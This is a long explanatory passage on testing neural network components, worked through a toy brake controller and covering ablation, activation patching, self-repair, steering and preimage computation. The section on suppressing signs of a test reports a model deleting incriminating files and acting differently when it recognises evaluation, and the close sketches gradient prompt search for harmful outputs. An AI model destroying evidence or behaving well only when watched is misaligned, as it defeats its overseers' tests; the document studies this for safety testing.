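Leakage is the more serious objection for a tester, because a leaky boundary makes a test of one module misleading. The best reply is that leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues' models grew, but those models had between 8 and 64 million parameters, and the trend may not continue in models a thousand times larger. Intern-S2's score of 64% after the deletion is weaker evidence against modular networks, because its knowledge had already spread throughout the model before anyone tried to move it. Routing from the start avoids this problem, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that removing a module has nearly the same effect as leaving its data out of training, at every scale it tried.

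Even if a module has a perfect boundary, removing it removes only knowledge the model has stored. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could restore the ability by putting the missing information into the prompt, as already happens with models whose developers filtered the training data. After confirming that the biology module is gone, a tester would still have to check what the model does when a user puts a biology textbook in the prompt.

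## What does running a part forwards show?

Deleting a module shows whether a network can do without it. To find out what a part contributes when present, a tester can run it forwards by setting its input or activation and following the effect towards the output. The brake controller example shows that the results can be misleading even when every part works correctly.

If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead of a car moving at 20 metres per second, impact is 1.5 seconds away. Then h1 = max(0, 40 − 30) = 10 and h2 = max(0, 30 − 10) = 20. The controller brakes only if h1, the score for braking, exceeds 1 + h2, the score for driving on. Since 10 is less than 21, the car drives on.

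### Running a part alone

The simplest forward test resembles a unit test. The tester runs the whole network on a set of inputs and records the numbers that enter the part. Then they write down what the part should compute, run it by itself on the recorded numbers, and compare its output with what they wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering in the same way: split the network into components, describe what each one does, and check the descriptions. If a check fails, either the description or the split has to change.

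Both units of the controller pass their tests. h1 should output how far past the obstacle the car would be after two more seconds, and it correctly gives 10 metres. h2 should output how much further than 10 metres away the obstacle is, and it correctly gives 20 metres. The units also pass under looser labels, with h1 detecting danger and h2 detecting that the obstacle is far. The mistake is in the last step, which lets a long distance outweigh a real danger, so testing either unit alone doesn't reveal it.

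Sharkey and colleagues say that we understand a network's decisions if we can predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, from what we know of its mechanisms. The two labels don't meet this standard, because nobody could tell from them whether a danger of 10 outweighs a distance of 20. The two formulas meet it only together with the rule that combines them. For most components of a language model, researchers have a label but no formula.

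The recorded inputs also limit the test. If every recorded drive had an obstacle within 10 metres, a broken h2 that always gave 0 would pass.

### Replacing an activation with one from another input

Activation patching leaves the part in place and changes what it passes on:

1. Choose two inputs on which the network behaves differently.
2. Run the network on one of them and save its activations.
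3. Run it on the other, but replace the chosen component's activation with the saved one. Let everything after it run as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output of the saved run.

In a drive with an obstacle 10 metres away and a speed of 10 metres per second, h1 = 10 and h2 = 0, so the controller brakes. In the failing case h1 is also 10, so patching h1 from one run into the other changes nothing. Patching h2 from this drive into the failing case replaces 20 with 0, and 10 exceeds 1, so the car brakes. Removing h2 has the same effect.

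The test has found that h2 makes the two runs differ, but h2 measured the distance correctly, so it isn't the faulty part. The controller would still be right at 30 metres without h2, because 2v − d > 1 is the whole rule it should follow. But in a network that also used the distance for other jobs, deleting a correct measurement of it would break those jobs.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising puts activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts activations from a run without the behaviour into a run that shows it, to test whether the activations they replace are necessary.

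These can give opposite impressions of the same parts. At 8 metres and 6 metres per second the controller brakes, with h1 = 4 and h2 = 0. At 30 metres and 10 metres per second it correctly keeps driving, with h1 = 0 and h2 = 20. The table shows what happens to each run when we patch in one unit's value from the other run.

| Patch | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising h1 | 4 > 21 | does not brake |
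| Denoising h2 | 0 > 1 | does not brake |
| Noising h1 | 0 > 1 | stops braking |
| Noising h2 | 4 > 21 | stops braking |

A tester who only tried denoising would conclude that neither unit matters for braking, and one who only tried noising would conclude that both do. Together, the results show that the controller needs both a high h1 and a low h2 to brake.

The guide also warns against measuring the result too coarsely. Suppose we patch the failing case with h2 = 10, from a drive with an obstacle 20 metres away. The controller still doesn't brake, since h1 = 10 doesn't exceed h2 + 1 = 11. Someone who only recorded whether the car braked would report no effect, although the braking score h1 − h2 − 1 rose from −11 to −1.

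In language models the corresponding choice is between probabilities and logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. If two tokens compete, raising the gap between their logits from 0 to 2 takes the leading token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising the gap from 6 to 8 takes it from 0.9975 to 0.9997. The patch adds 2 to the gap both times, but the second effect would be invisible on a plot of probabilities. The guide recommends using several measures, at least one of them close to linear in the logits.

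### The choice of replacement

Each of these tests needs a value to replace the real one. In the failing case, the controller brakes if we replace h2 with any number below 9, so setting h2 to zero restores braking. Mean ablation restores it only if the average value of h2 is below 9. On a dataset of motorway drives, the average might be 50, and h2 would look irrelevant to the failure. Another common method, resample ablation, takes the replacement from a randomly chosen input. This would restore braking whenever the other drive had an obstacle nearer than 19 metres.

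Researchers have met the same problem in language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect, on models with up to six billion parameters, and found that these choices could change which parts looked important. It recommends symmetric token replacement, which swaps words in the prompt for comparable ones, such as one name for another. It found tentative evidence that some other ways of corrupting the input put models into states unlike those they normally reach, which would make the conclusions unreliable.

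### Running the last layers on an intermediate state

After its last layer, a transformer converts its running total into logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this conversion early. The tester takes the running total z after some middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and computes

logits = RMSNorm(z) × W

where RMSNorm rescales the total to a standard size and W is the model's own table for converting it into one score per token. (This is the form for models that use RMSNorm. GPT-2, the model in the original work, uses a similar step called LayerNorm.) The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

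The controller can be treated as a network of this kind if h1 and h2 act one after the other. Its running total, the braking score, starts at −1. In the failing case, h1 adds 10, bringing the score to 9, and h2 then subtracts 20, bringing it to −11. Applying the lens after h1 gives "brake", which shows that the information needed for the right decision was present and that something later overturned it. But a tester who read only this intermediate state would have wrongly predicted that the car would brake.

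McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that late MLP layers in a language model often lower the score of the token the model favours. The lens can therefore overstate what an earlier layer contributes to the final answer.

Later methods replace the model's own conversion with a learned one. The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) is a conversion trained to match the model's real output more closely than the plain lens does. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an "activation verbalizer", a language model that Anthropic trained to put the content of the activations at one token into ordinary language. The verbalizer may make things up, so according to the summary, researchers treat a concept as well supported only if it keeps appearing across several tokens.

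That check catches random inventions but not systematic errors, since a reader that always misreads a certain pattern would do so at every token. A learned reader can also pick up information in the activations that the model never uses, as happened with the motion and colour signals in the networks of Saha and colleagues. One way to find out whether the model uses the information is to patch the activation and watch the output.

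### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, in a language model with seven billion parameters, removing a part that contributed a lot to the output usually did less damage than its contribution would suggest. One would expect at least as much damage, since removal should also disturb later layers that depend on the part.

They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, found by applying the lens to the layer's output alone. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and rerun all later layers. In most layers and on most prompts, the direct effect was larger than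 the total effect.

To see why, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer and used the lens to measure all the others again. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more, and the late MLP layers, which usually lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and it is generally known as self-repair.

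They give a simple model of two ways in which it can happen. An output y is the sum of a component x, which normally equals u, and a later component f that can see x:

- **Self-repair.** f is 0 while x = u, and becomes u if x takes any other value. Then y = u whether or not we set x to zero.
- **Erasure.** f = −x. Then y = 0 whether or not we set x to zero.

In both cases removing x has no effect on y, even though x is doing something and f is reacting to it. The spare copy in Vigouroux and Sharkey's case was running all the time, so ablating both copies would have revealed it. A backup that switches on only after the original is removed is harder to find, because it looks idle on every ordinary input.

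Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If we remove the head and the logit drops by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many late-layer heads across models of different families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For some heads, it varied so much that there was no clear relation between the head's direct effect and the drop in the logit when the head was removed. On some tokens, the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

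Some of the compensation came from a few neurons. In over 40% of the cases Rushing and Nanda examined in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution. Many such neurons normally cancel part of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. In the smaller model where Rushing and Nanda checked this, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. A tester therefore can't draw up a fixed list of backups and remove them along with the head.

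Nobody has settled why networks do this. An earlier study attributed it to dropout, which would reward a network for having backups, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda favour, with many reservations, the idea that successive layers refine a guess. On this view, if a head that copies a name is missing, the signal that the text needs a name remains, and a later head that can do the same job responds to it. However, some very common heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, didn't seem to have replacements, which is evidence against this idea.

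Little damage from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think that searching for circuits still mostly works, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even at half their true effect. They worry about borderline components, and about narrow sets of inputs on which the model may fully repair the damage. The second worry applies to someone who removes a part to show that a model can't do something dangerous, because they usually test on a narrow set of inputs and will read an unchanged output as proof that the part wasn't involved.

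### Activations the network never meets

Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured had nothing to do with backups. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running total by a factor S that grows with the total's size. A head that predicts the right token usually points in the same direction as other parts that predict it, so removing the head makes the total smaller and lowers the factor to some S′. Dividing by a smaller number makes all the remaining contributions larger. The change in the correct token's logit is then

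(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The logit has recovered more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they regard the figure as rough. The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most, the factor fell on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Setting the output of another head in the last layer to zero could raise the logit of a token that the head had been supporting. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding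 the factor fixed while ablating.

More broadly, an intervention can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce, and training did not teach the network to behave sensibly there. In the controller, neither unit can be negative, so we learn nothing about how the controller drives from setting h2 to −10. That setting makes the controller brake for an obstacle 30 metres away when the car is parked, since 0 exceeds −9.

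### Pushing an activation to extremes

Pushing an activation far outside its normal range can still reveal how the network is wired. Setting h2 to 1,000 in the failing case stops the car from braking at any speed below about 500 metres per second. This shows that h2 has no ceiling, so a large enough distance reading can outweigh any danger. It doesn't show which real distances and speeds cause the failure, and working backwards from the decision is a better way to find those.

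In activation steering, researchers pick a direction in a language model's activations that seems to represent some concept. They add a multiple of it while the model runs, or subtract it to suppress the concept. One way to find a direction is to run the model on two prompts that differ only in that concept and subtract one set of activations from the other. Another is to use a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

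The push has to be strong enough to change the model's behaviour but not so strong that the model produces garbled text. Even within that range, a tester can't always tell whether a change comes from the concept or from mild damage. The usual control is to push equally hard in random directions.

### Suppressing signs of a test

Anthropic has used steering to check its own safety tests. A model that can recognize a test may behave better in it than in real use, and the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to find out whether this explained the model's good results. The main test had 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

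The researchers chose 14 directions that might be involved in recognizing tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a simulated conversation for testing an AI and one describing an ordinary conversation. They then reran the scenarios, subtracting one direction at a time at every token.

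Suppressing any of the 14 features made the model mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 1–5% or none. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misconduct. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

In one scenario, the model worked for a company while secretly sharing its techniques with students, and could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window when nothing would be logged. Without steering, it refused emphatically and didn't mention a test. With the testing direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't write that it is being tested. Another possible explanation,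 according to Anthropic, is that steering made the model reason less well. The steered model deleted the files without any written deliberation, which was unusual for misconduct in these scenarios.

The random features are a good control for the ten autoencoder features but a weaker one for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because those directions had different strengths. The 8–9% rate is the highest of 14 attempts, at strengths the researchers had tuned to make the effects as large as possible, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical suppression.

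Results varied across other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned a test every time, and suppression raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and misconduct stayed at zero. An earlier version from the same training run was more sensitive to suppression, and on some settings misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests explains some, but not all, of the improvement in behaviour during training. Comparing the two versions supports this only if suppression worked about equally well on both.

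In a further experiment, another AI model acted as a user or operator and tried to draw out bad behaviour over long conversations. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but did not make it pursue harmful aims of its own.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, and the effects have stayed modest. With Claude Opus 4.7, deception and important omissions rose slightly more than with earlier models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included a section on analysing model internals to help judge how reliable the alignment tests were.

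Steering has also turned up effects that you wouldn't expect from a representation's label or from reading what activates it. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards representations of positive emotion increased destructive actions, and steering it towards representations of negative emotion reduced them.

The hardest question is what a suppressed model represents. Anthropic hopes that it approximates the model in ordinary use, when nothing suggests a test. But it may be more like the controller with h2 at −10, in a state that ordinary use never produces. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might be more likely to help with misuse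 in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or the model might recognize misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests, and suppression had removed a working safeguard.

Mowshowitz replied that it shouldn't be hard to test which reading is right. One way would be to take requests for misuse from real conversations, check whether the same directions are active on them, and see how often the unsteered model complies. If the directions are active there too, that would support the second reading. If they are inactive and the model complies more often than it does in tests, that would support the first. Both checks would use the unaltered model in states it actually reaches.

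## What does running a part in reverse show?

Running a network or one of its parts in reverse means starting from an output, or from the activation of one component, and looking for the inputs that produce it. The set of all such inputs is called its preimage.

In the brake controller, the preimage of h1 = 10 is the line 2v − d = 10. The line contains the failing case, where the obstacle is 30 metres away and the car moves at 20 metres per second. It also contains a car that moves at 5 metres per second with no distance left. Someone who knows only that h1 is 10 can't tell the two cases apart.

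Most networks have no unique inverse, because different inputs can give the same output. For example, h1 turns two numbers into one, so many inputs give the same value. Nancy, Maillet and Barbier point out in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) that an output has infinitely many inputs whenever a network has more inputs than outputs. Applying max(0, x) also loses information, because it turns every negative total into 0. If h1 is 0, the tester learns only that 2v is at most d.

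Running a part in reverse can check whether a forward intervention was realistic. One of the forward tests used h2 = −10, which no input produces. Another used h1 = 10 and h2 = 1,000, which requires an obstacle 1,010 metres away and a car moving at 510 metres per second, well above the speed of sound.

### Working back through the layers

A network built from weighted sums and max(0, x) is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs divide into regions and the network is a single weighted sum within each one. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) explains how to compute the exact preimage of a set of outputs for such a network, which is the set of all inputs whose outputs fall in that set. If linear inequalities describe the set of outputs, its preimage is a union of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides (polygons when there are two inputs).

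The controller drives on when h1 − h2 ≤ 1. To find the preimage of this decision, we take each combination of on units (above zero) and off units (at zero), replace each max with the expression inside it if the unit is on or with 0 if it is off, and rewrite the condition in terms of d and v.

| h1 | h2 | Drives in this case | Where the controller drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2v > d and d > 10 | v ≤ d − 4.5 |
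| on | off | 2v > d and d ≤ 10 | 2v − d ≤ 1 |
| off | on | 2v ≤ d and d > 10 | everywhere |
| off | off | 2v ≤ d and d ≤ 10 | everywhere |

The controller should brake when 2v − d exceeds 1, that is, when v is above (d + 1)/2. In the last three rows, the controller never drives on when it should brake, so all the failures are in the first row. They occur when d is above 10 and v is above (d + 1)/2 but at most d − 4.5. At 30 metres, for example, the controller fails at speeds above 15.5 and up to 25.5 metres per second. The failure region is a wedge that starts at 10 metres and 5.5 metres per second and widens with distance.

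The preimage contains every failure, which proves that the controller makes the right decision everywhere else. A tester using forward runs might find the failure at 30 metres and 20 metres per second, but no number of forward runs could give this result.

Forets and Schilling show the same advantage on a network that was trained rather than designed by hand. They trained two hidden layers of three units each to compute x²/20, using 100 examples with x between −20 and 20, so the training outputs never went above 20. Then they computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. For the true function, these are 44.72 to 45.83 and their negatives. For the network, they are 68.46 to 71.48 and −80.88 to −77.35, so it is badly wrong outside its training range and no longer symmetrical. A forward tester would not have known where to look for these inputs. They also computed the preimage of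 all outputs at or below zero and found it empty, which proves that the network never gives a negative output.

### Why the number of pieces grows

The controller has two units, so there are four cases. With S units there can be up to 2^S cases, and Nancy and colleagues solve a separate system of inequalities for each one. Twenty units can give about a million cases, and a hundred about 10³⁰.

Many of these combinations never occur, especially when there are few inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the maximum number of linear regions for one hidden layer of n units with k inputs:

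C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. With two inputs and two units, the maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table. With two inputs and 100 units, it is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, which a computer can handle easily. But with 100 inputs and 100 units, it is the full 2¹⁰⁰, and even a tiny image has hundreds of inputs.

Adding layers also multiplies the number of regions. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four units per layer. Each layer folds the range of its input, which quadruples the number of regions. Ten such layers produce about a million regions with only 40 units.

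Exponential region counts are worst cases. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They argue that trained networks also stay far below the exponential limit. The result for straight lines is encouraging for someone who varies one input at a time, but a preimage has to cover every direction at once.

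The problem is probably unavoidable in general. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that just counting the regions is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows how to do that without the time exploding as the puzzle grows. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing an exact preimage is also #P-hard.

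Computing exact preimages is slow even for small networks. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed an exact method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, which assigns a car to one of four parking lots. The method took about 53 minutes per preimage. It averaged 106 minutes on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 neurons, and could not handle controllers with two layers of 64 units.

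### Inner and outer approximations

For larger networks, researchers approximate the preimage with simpler shapes. An inner approximation contains only inputs that belong to the preimage, though it may miss some. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage and perhaps other inputs. If the preimage is the set of inputs that cause a failure, every input in the inner approximation causes it, and no input outside the outer approximation does.

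Most of these methods replace max(0, x) with straight-line bounds. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then max(0, x) is at most u(x − l)/(u − l) and at least αx, for any α between 0 and 1.

Suppose we want the inputs for which the brake controller drives on, with d between 20 and 40 and v between 0 and 30. In this range h2 is always on, so h2 = d − 10, and the controller drives on if h1 ≤ d − 9. The total entering h1, 2v − d, lies between −40 and 40, so h1 is at most (2v − d + 40)/2. If this upper bound is at most d − 9, the car certainly drives on, which gives v ≤ 1.5d − 29. At 30 metres, this condition covers speeds up to 16, while the true limit is 25.5. The car does drive on at every speed the approximation covers, but the approximation confirms only the failures between 15.5 and 16.

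To improve it, we can split the drives into those where h1 is on and those where it is off. Where h1 is on, it equals 2v − d exactly, so we don't need an estimate and the limit rises to 25.5. Zhang and colleagues' method, PREMAP, does this repeatedly, each time splitting the group of inputs where the approximation falls furthest short. It can stop at any time with a valid answer.

On the parking network, the approximate method took about a second, compared with 53 minutes for the exact method, and its inner approximation covered about 95% of the preimage. On the aircraft networks, it took 11 seconds and covered 91%, using 15 polyhedra compared with 131 in the exact answer. It also handled the controllers with two layers of 64 units, taking 13 to 76 seconds and covering about 75%.

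An inner approximation also gives a lower limit on how common a behaviour is. In the example above, about 31% of the combinations of distance and speed fall in the failure region, but this would be the failure rate on the road only if all the combinations were equally likely. The method in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the tester weight some inputs more heavily than others. It also works on convolutional networks. For example, a tester can let the pixels in one patch of a traffic sign photograph take any colours, and estimate how many of the possible patches leave the classification unchanged.

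Outer approximations are useful for ruling out danger. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses them to find the states from which a controller would steer into an obstacle at the next step. Repeating the calculation finds the states two steps before a collision, then three, and so on. The approximations are convex, meaning they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, so they can include inputs that don't produce the output in question. For the parabola network, the smallest convex set that contains both answers runs from −80.88 to 71.48 and includes every training input. Splitting the inputs into groups first avoids this but takes more computation.

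Some newer methods give probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes a method that learns the regions from random samples. It guarantees with high confidence that the regions cover most of the preimage and contain few inputs from outside it. The method gives compact descriptions of the preimage on tasks where exact and provable methods fail to scale. But a tester looking for rare failures may care most about the few wrong inputs that the guarantee allows.

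All of these calculations can start from an internal activation as easily as from an output, because the layers before that activation are themselves a network. But even the largest networks here are tiny compared with a language model.

### Searching for one input with gradients

For a large model, a tester can search for one input in the preimage instead of finding the whole preimage. Activation maximisation starts from some input and calculates how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the chosen component. It then changes each number in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Hod and colleagues used this method to search for images that excite whole clusters of neurons. Inversion searches in the same way for an input that produces a particular activation or output.

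Activation maximisation on h1 lowers the distance by one unit for every two units it adds to the speed, and never stops. If we limit the distance to between 0 and 100 metres and the speed to at most 50 metres per second, it ends with a car at 50 metres per second and an obstacle at 0 metres. This correctly suggests that h1 responds to fast cars near obstacles. It doesn't show what a typical input for h1 looks like, or that h1 also responds to obstacles 90 metres away.

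Inversion has a different weakness. Its answer depends on where the search starts. A search for h1 = 10 that starts at 30 metres and 18 metres per second ends at 29.2 metres and 19.6 metres per second. From another starting point, it may end elsewhere on the line. If the search starts with a parked car 30 metres from an obstacle, it never moves, because h1 is 0 there and small changes to the input don't affect it. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no input exists, whereas an empty preimage proves it.

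With images, the search can also end at inputs that mean nothing to a person. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, studied this with classifiers of handwritten digits. For two vision transformers, they started from a random image and ran a standard equation-solving algorithm for up to 30 rounds. For simpler networks with one, two or six layers, they worked backwards:

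1. Choose the output probabilities, such as a high one for "7" and low ones for the other digits, and compute scores that would give them.
2. Undo the activation function. They used SELU, which, unlike max(0, x), gives a different output for every input.
3. Undo the weights by computing one set of incoming activations that gives the required totals. Then add a random combination of the directions that the weights ignore.
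4. Repeat for each earlier layer until an image comes out, and run that image forwards to check it.

The third step uses the lost information. In the brake controller, adding 2 metres to the distance and 1 metre per second to the speed leaves 2v − d unchanged. Starting from 0 metres and 5 metres per second, 15 such changes give 30 metres and 20 metres per second, and h1 stays at 10 throughout. A one-layer classifier turns the 784 pixels of a digit image into ten scores, so at least 774 independent directions change the image without changing the scores.

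The classifiers assigned every generated image a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit. Images from the one-layer network looked slightly like digits, while those from the deeper networks and the transformers looked like random noise. Yet the classifiers had accuracies between 91.5% and 99.8%.

Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the networks are vulnerable, and that the images become more random as networks become more complex. The abstract calls the scores "near perfect", but the threshold was only 0.9. Some of the randomness comes from the method, since both searches use random numbers. The researchers' earlier searches, which began with training images, returned images that looked like training images. The noise therefore shows that the preimage of "7" includes a great many images that nobody would call a 7, not that the network uses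 noise to classify a real 7. Which of these images a tester sees depends on where the search starts.

This also limits what a tester can learn from a preimage's volume. Almost all possible images are noise, so knowing that the classifier outputs "7" on 12% of them would tell a tester almost nothing about how it classifies handwriting. Björklund and colleagues avoid this problem when they vary one patch of a real photograph.

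The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that visualize what neurons and layers respond to as giving qualitative insight but lacking rigour. That seems fair for activation maximisation, which can suggest a label for a component that the tester then has to check on other inputs.

### Generating inputs that share an activation

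For text, a tester can train a second network to produce realistic inputs from an activation. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) do this in *InversionView*, and argue that the information in an activation is whatever the inputs that produce it have in common. If an activation is the same for every sentence whose subject is John, and different for every other sentence, then it contains "the subject is John" and nothing else.

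In a real model, two inputs almost never give exactly the same activation, so Huang and colleagues allow a margin:

preimage of z = all inputs x for which D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here z is the activation under study, f(x) is the same component's activation on input x, D measures the distance between them, and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. In most of their experiments, D is the length of the difference divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1. For h1 = 10 in the brake controller, this threshold allows values from 9 to 11, so the line becomes a strip. At 30 metres, the strip contains speeds from 19.5 to 20.5 metres per second.

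There are far too many possible texts to test each one, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder, a language model that learns to reconstruct an input from the activation it produced. To get varied samples, they add noise to the activation and make the decoder choose less likely words more often. They then run every sample through the original model and measure how far its activation is from z. They discard samples that are too far away, so the decoder doesn't have to be right every time.

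In the first of their case studies, a small transformer counts letters. Given the text "gmgcg|g:", it should answer 3, the number of times "g" appears before the bar. In the first layer, just before the MLP block, texts with four occurrences were about as close to the activation as texts with three. After the MLP block, only texts with three remained within the threshold, so the block had made the count more precise. In the next layer, the samples still had the same count, but the letter being counted varied, since the model doesn't need it for its answer. Huang and colleagues confirmed this account by activation patching.

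They also tested the method on GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then stop after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found 26 attention heads that handle this task and worked out their roles through specially designed experiments. The decoder's samples suggested a different interpretation for only three of these heads, which had also been hard to interpret with the older methods.

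The most useful result for a tester comes from a transformer that adds two three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Huang and colleagues studied how it produces the first digit of the answer. Samples for three attention heads had the same hundreds digits, and samples for a fourth had the same tens digits, which help determine whether to carry a one. But the ones digits did not consistently reach the place where the model computes the first digit. They matter in a sum like 347 + 253, where the tens digits add up to 9 and a carry from the ones makes them 10. The correct answer is 600, but a model that misses the carry writes a 5 first. This flaw explained every mistake the model made, so studying individual parts showed which inputs cause the whole network to fail.

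In the larger GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues looked only at a few attention heads that help recall facts, and did not attempt a full explanation. The samples sometimes showed in advance that the model would answer wrongly.

The method can still mislead. Huang and colleagues adjusted ε until the samples showed coherent concepts, which gives a researcher some freedom to find the concept they expect. The distance D treats every direction in the activations alike, but later layers may depend heavily on a few of them. Checking each sample doesn't show whether the samples cover the whole preimage. Huang and colleagues compared the samples with a full list of inputs in one case study, and elsewhere looked for counterexamples and found none.

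That last weakness matters most for edge cases. A decoder trained on sentences about Mary and John produces similar sentences, not strange texts that give the same activation. A gradient search readily finds strange inputs but does not distinguish plausible inputs from implausible ones. A tester who relies on either method alone will see only part of the preimage.

### Descriptions in words

Reading dozens of samples for every activation takes a lot of work, so Huang and colleagues also gave the samples to Claude 3, a language model from Anthropic, and asked what they had in common. For the addition model, Claude 3's summaries had some flaws but gave the main information in almost all cases.

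Other tools don't use samples. One approach inserts the activation into a language model as it processes a different prompt, such as a request for a description, and lets the model continue. Another trains a language model to take activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them. Anthropic's activation verbalizer is an example of the second approach.

A description is quicker to read than a list of samples but harder to check. The tester can run a sample from InversionView through the original model and discard it if its activation is too far off. A sentence such as "the model suspects a test" has no activation to compare, but the tester can write new inputs that fit the description and run them forwards. Suppose a reader described h1 = 10 as "the car is moving at 20 metres per second". With an obstacle 10 metres away, that speed gives h1 = 30, so the description is wrong,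 although it was true of the drive that produced the activation. "The car would overshoot by 10 metres in two seconds" passes, because every drive that fits it gives h1 = 10.

This test also catches a reader that guesses the input from clues in the activation and describes the input instead of the activation. But it only works when the description is precise enough for us to know which inputs to write.

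### Running a language model backwards

A tester may want to start from something a language model might write, such as instructions for a crime, instead of an activation, and find the prompts that lead to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, which is too many to try. The tester can't use gradients directly either, because a token can't change by a small amount.

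Prompt search gets around this by using gradients as a guide. The tester chooses a target output and starts with any prompt. The search uses the gradients to find replacements for each token that might make the target more likely, tries a number of them, keeps the best one, and repeats. Just as image searches end with noise, prompt search often ends with a string of unrelated words and symbols, because nothing in the objective requires a prompt that a person would write.

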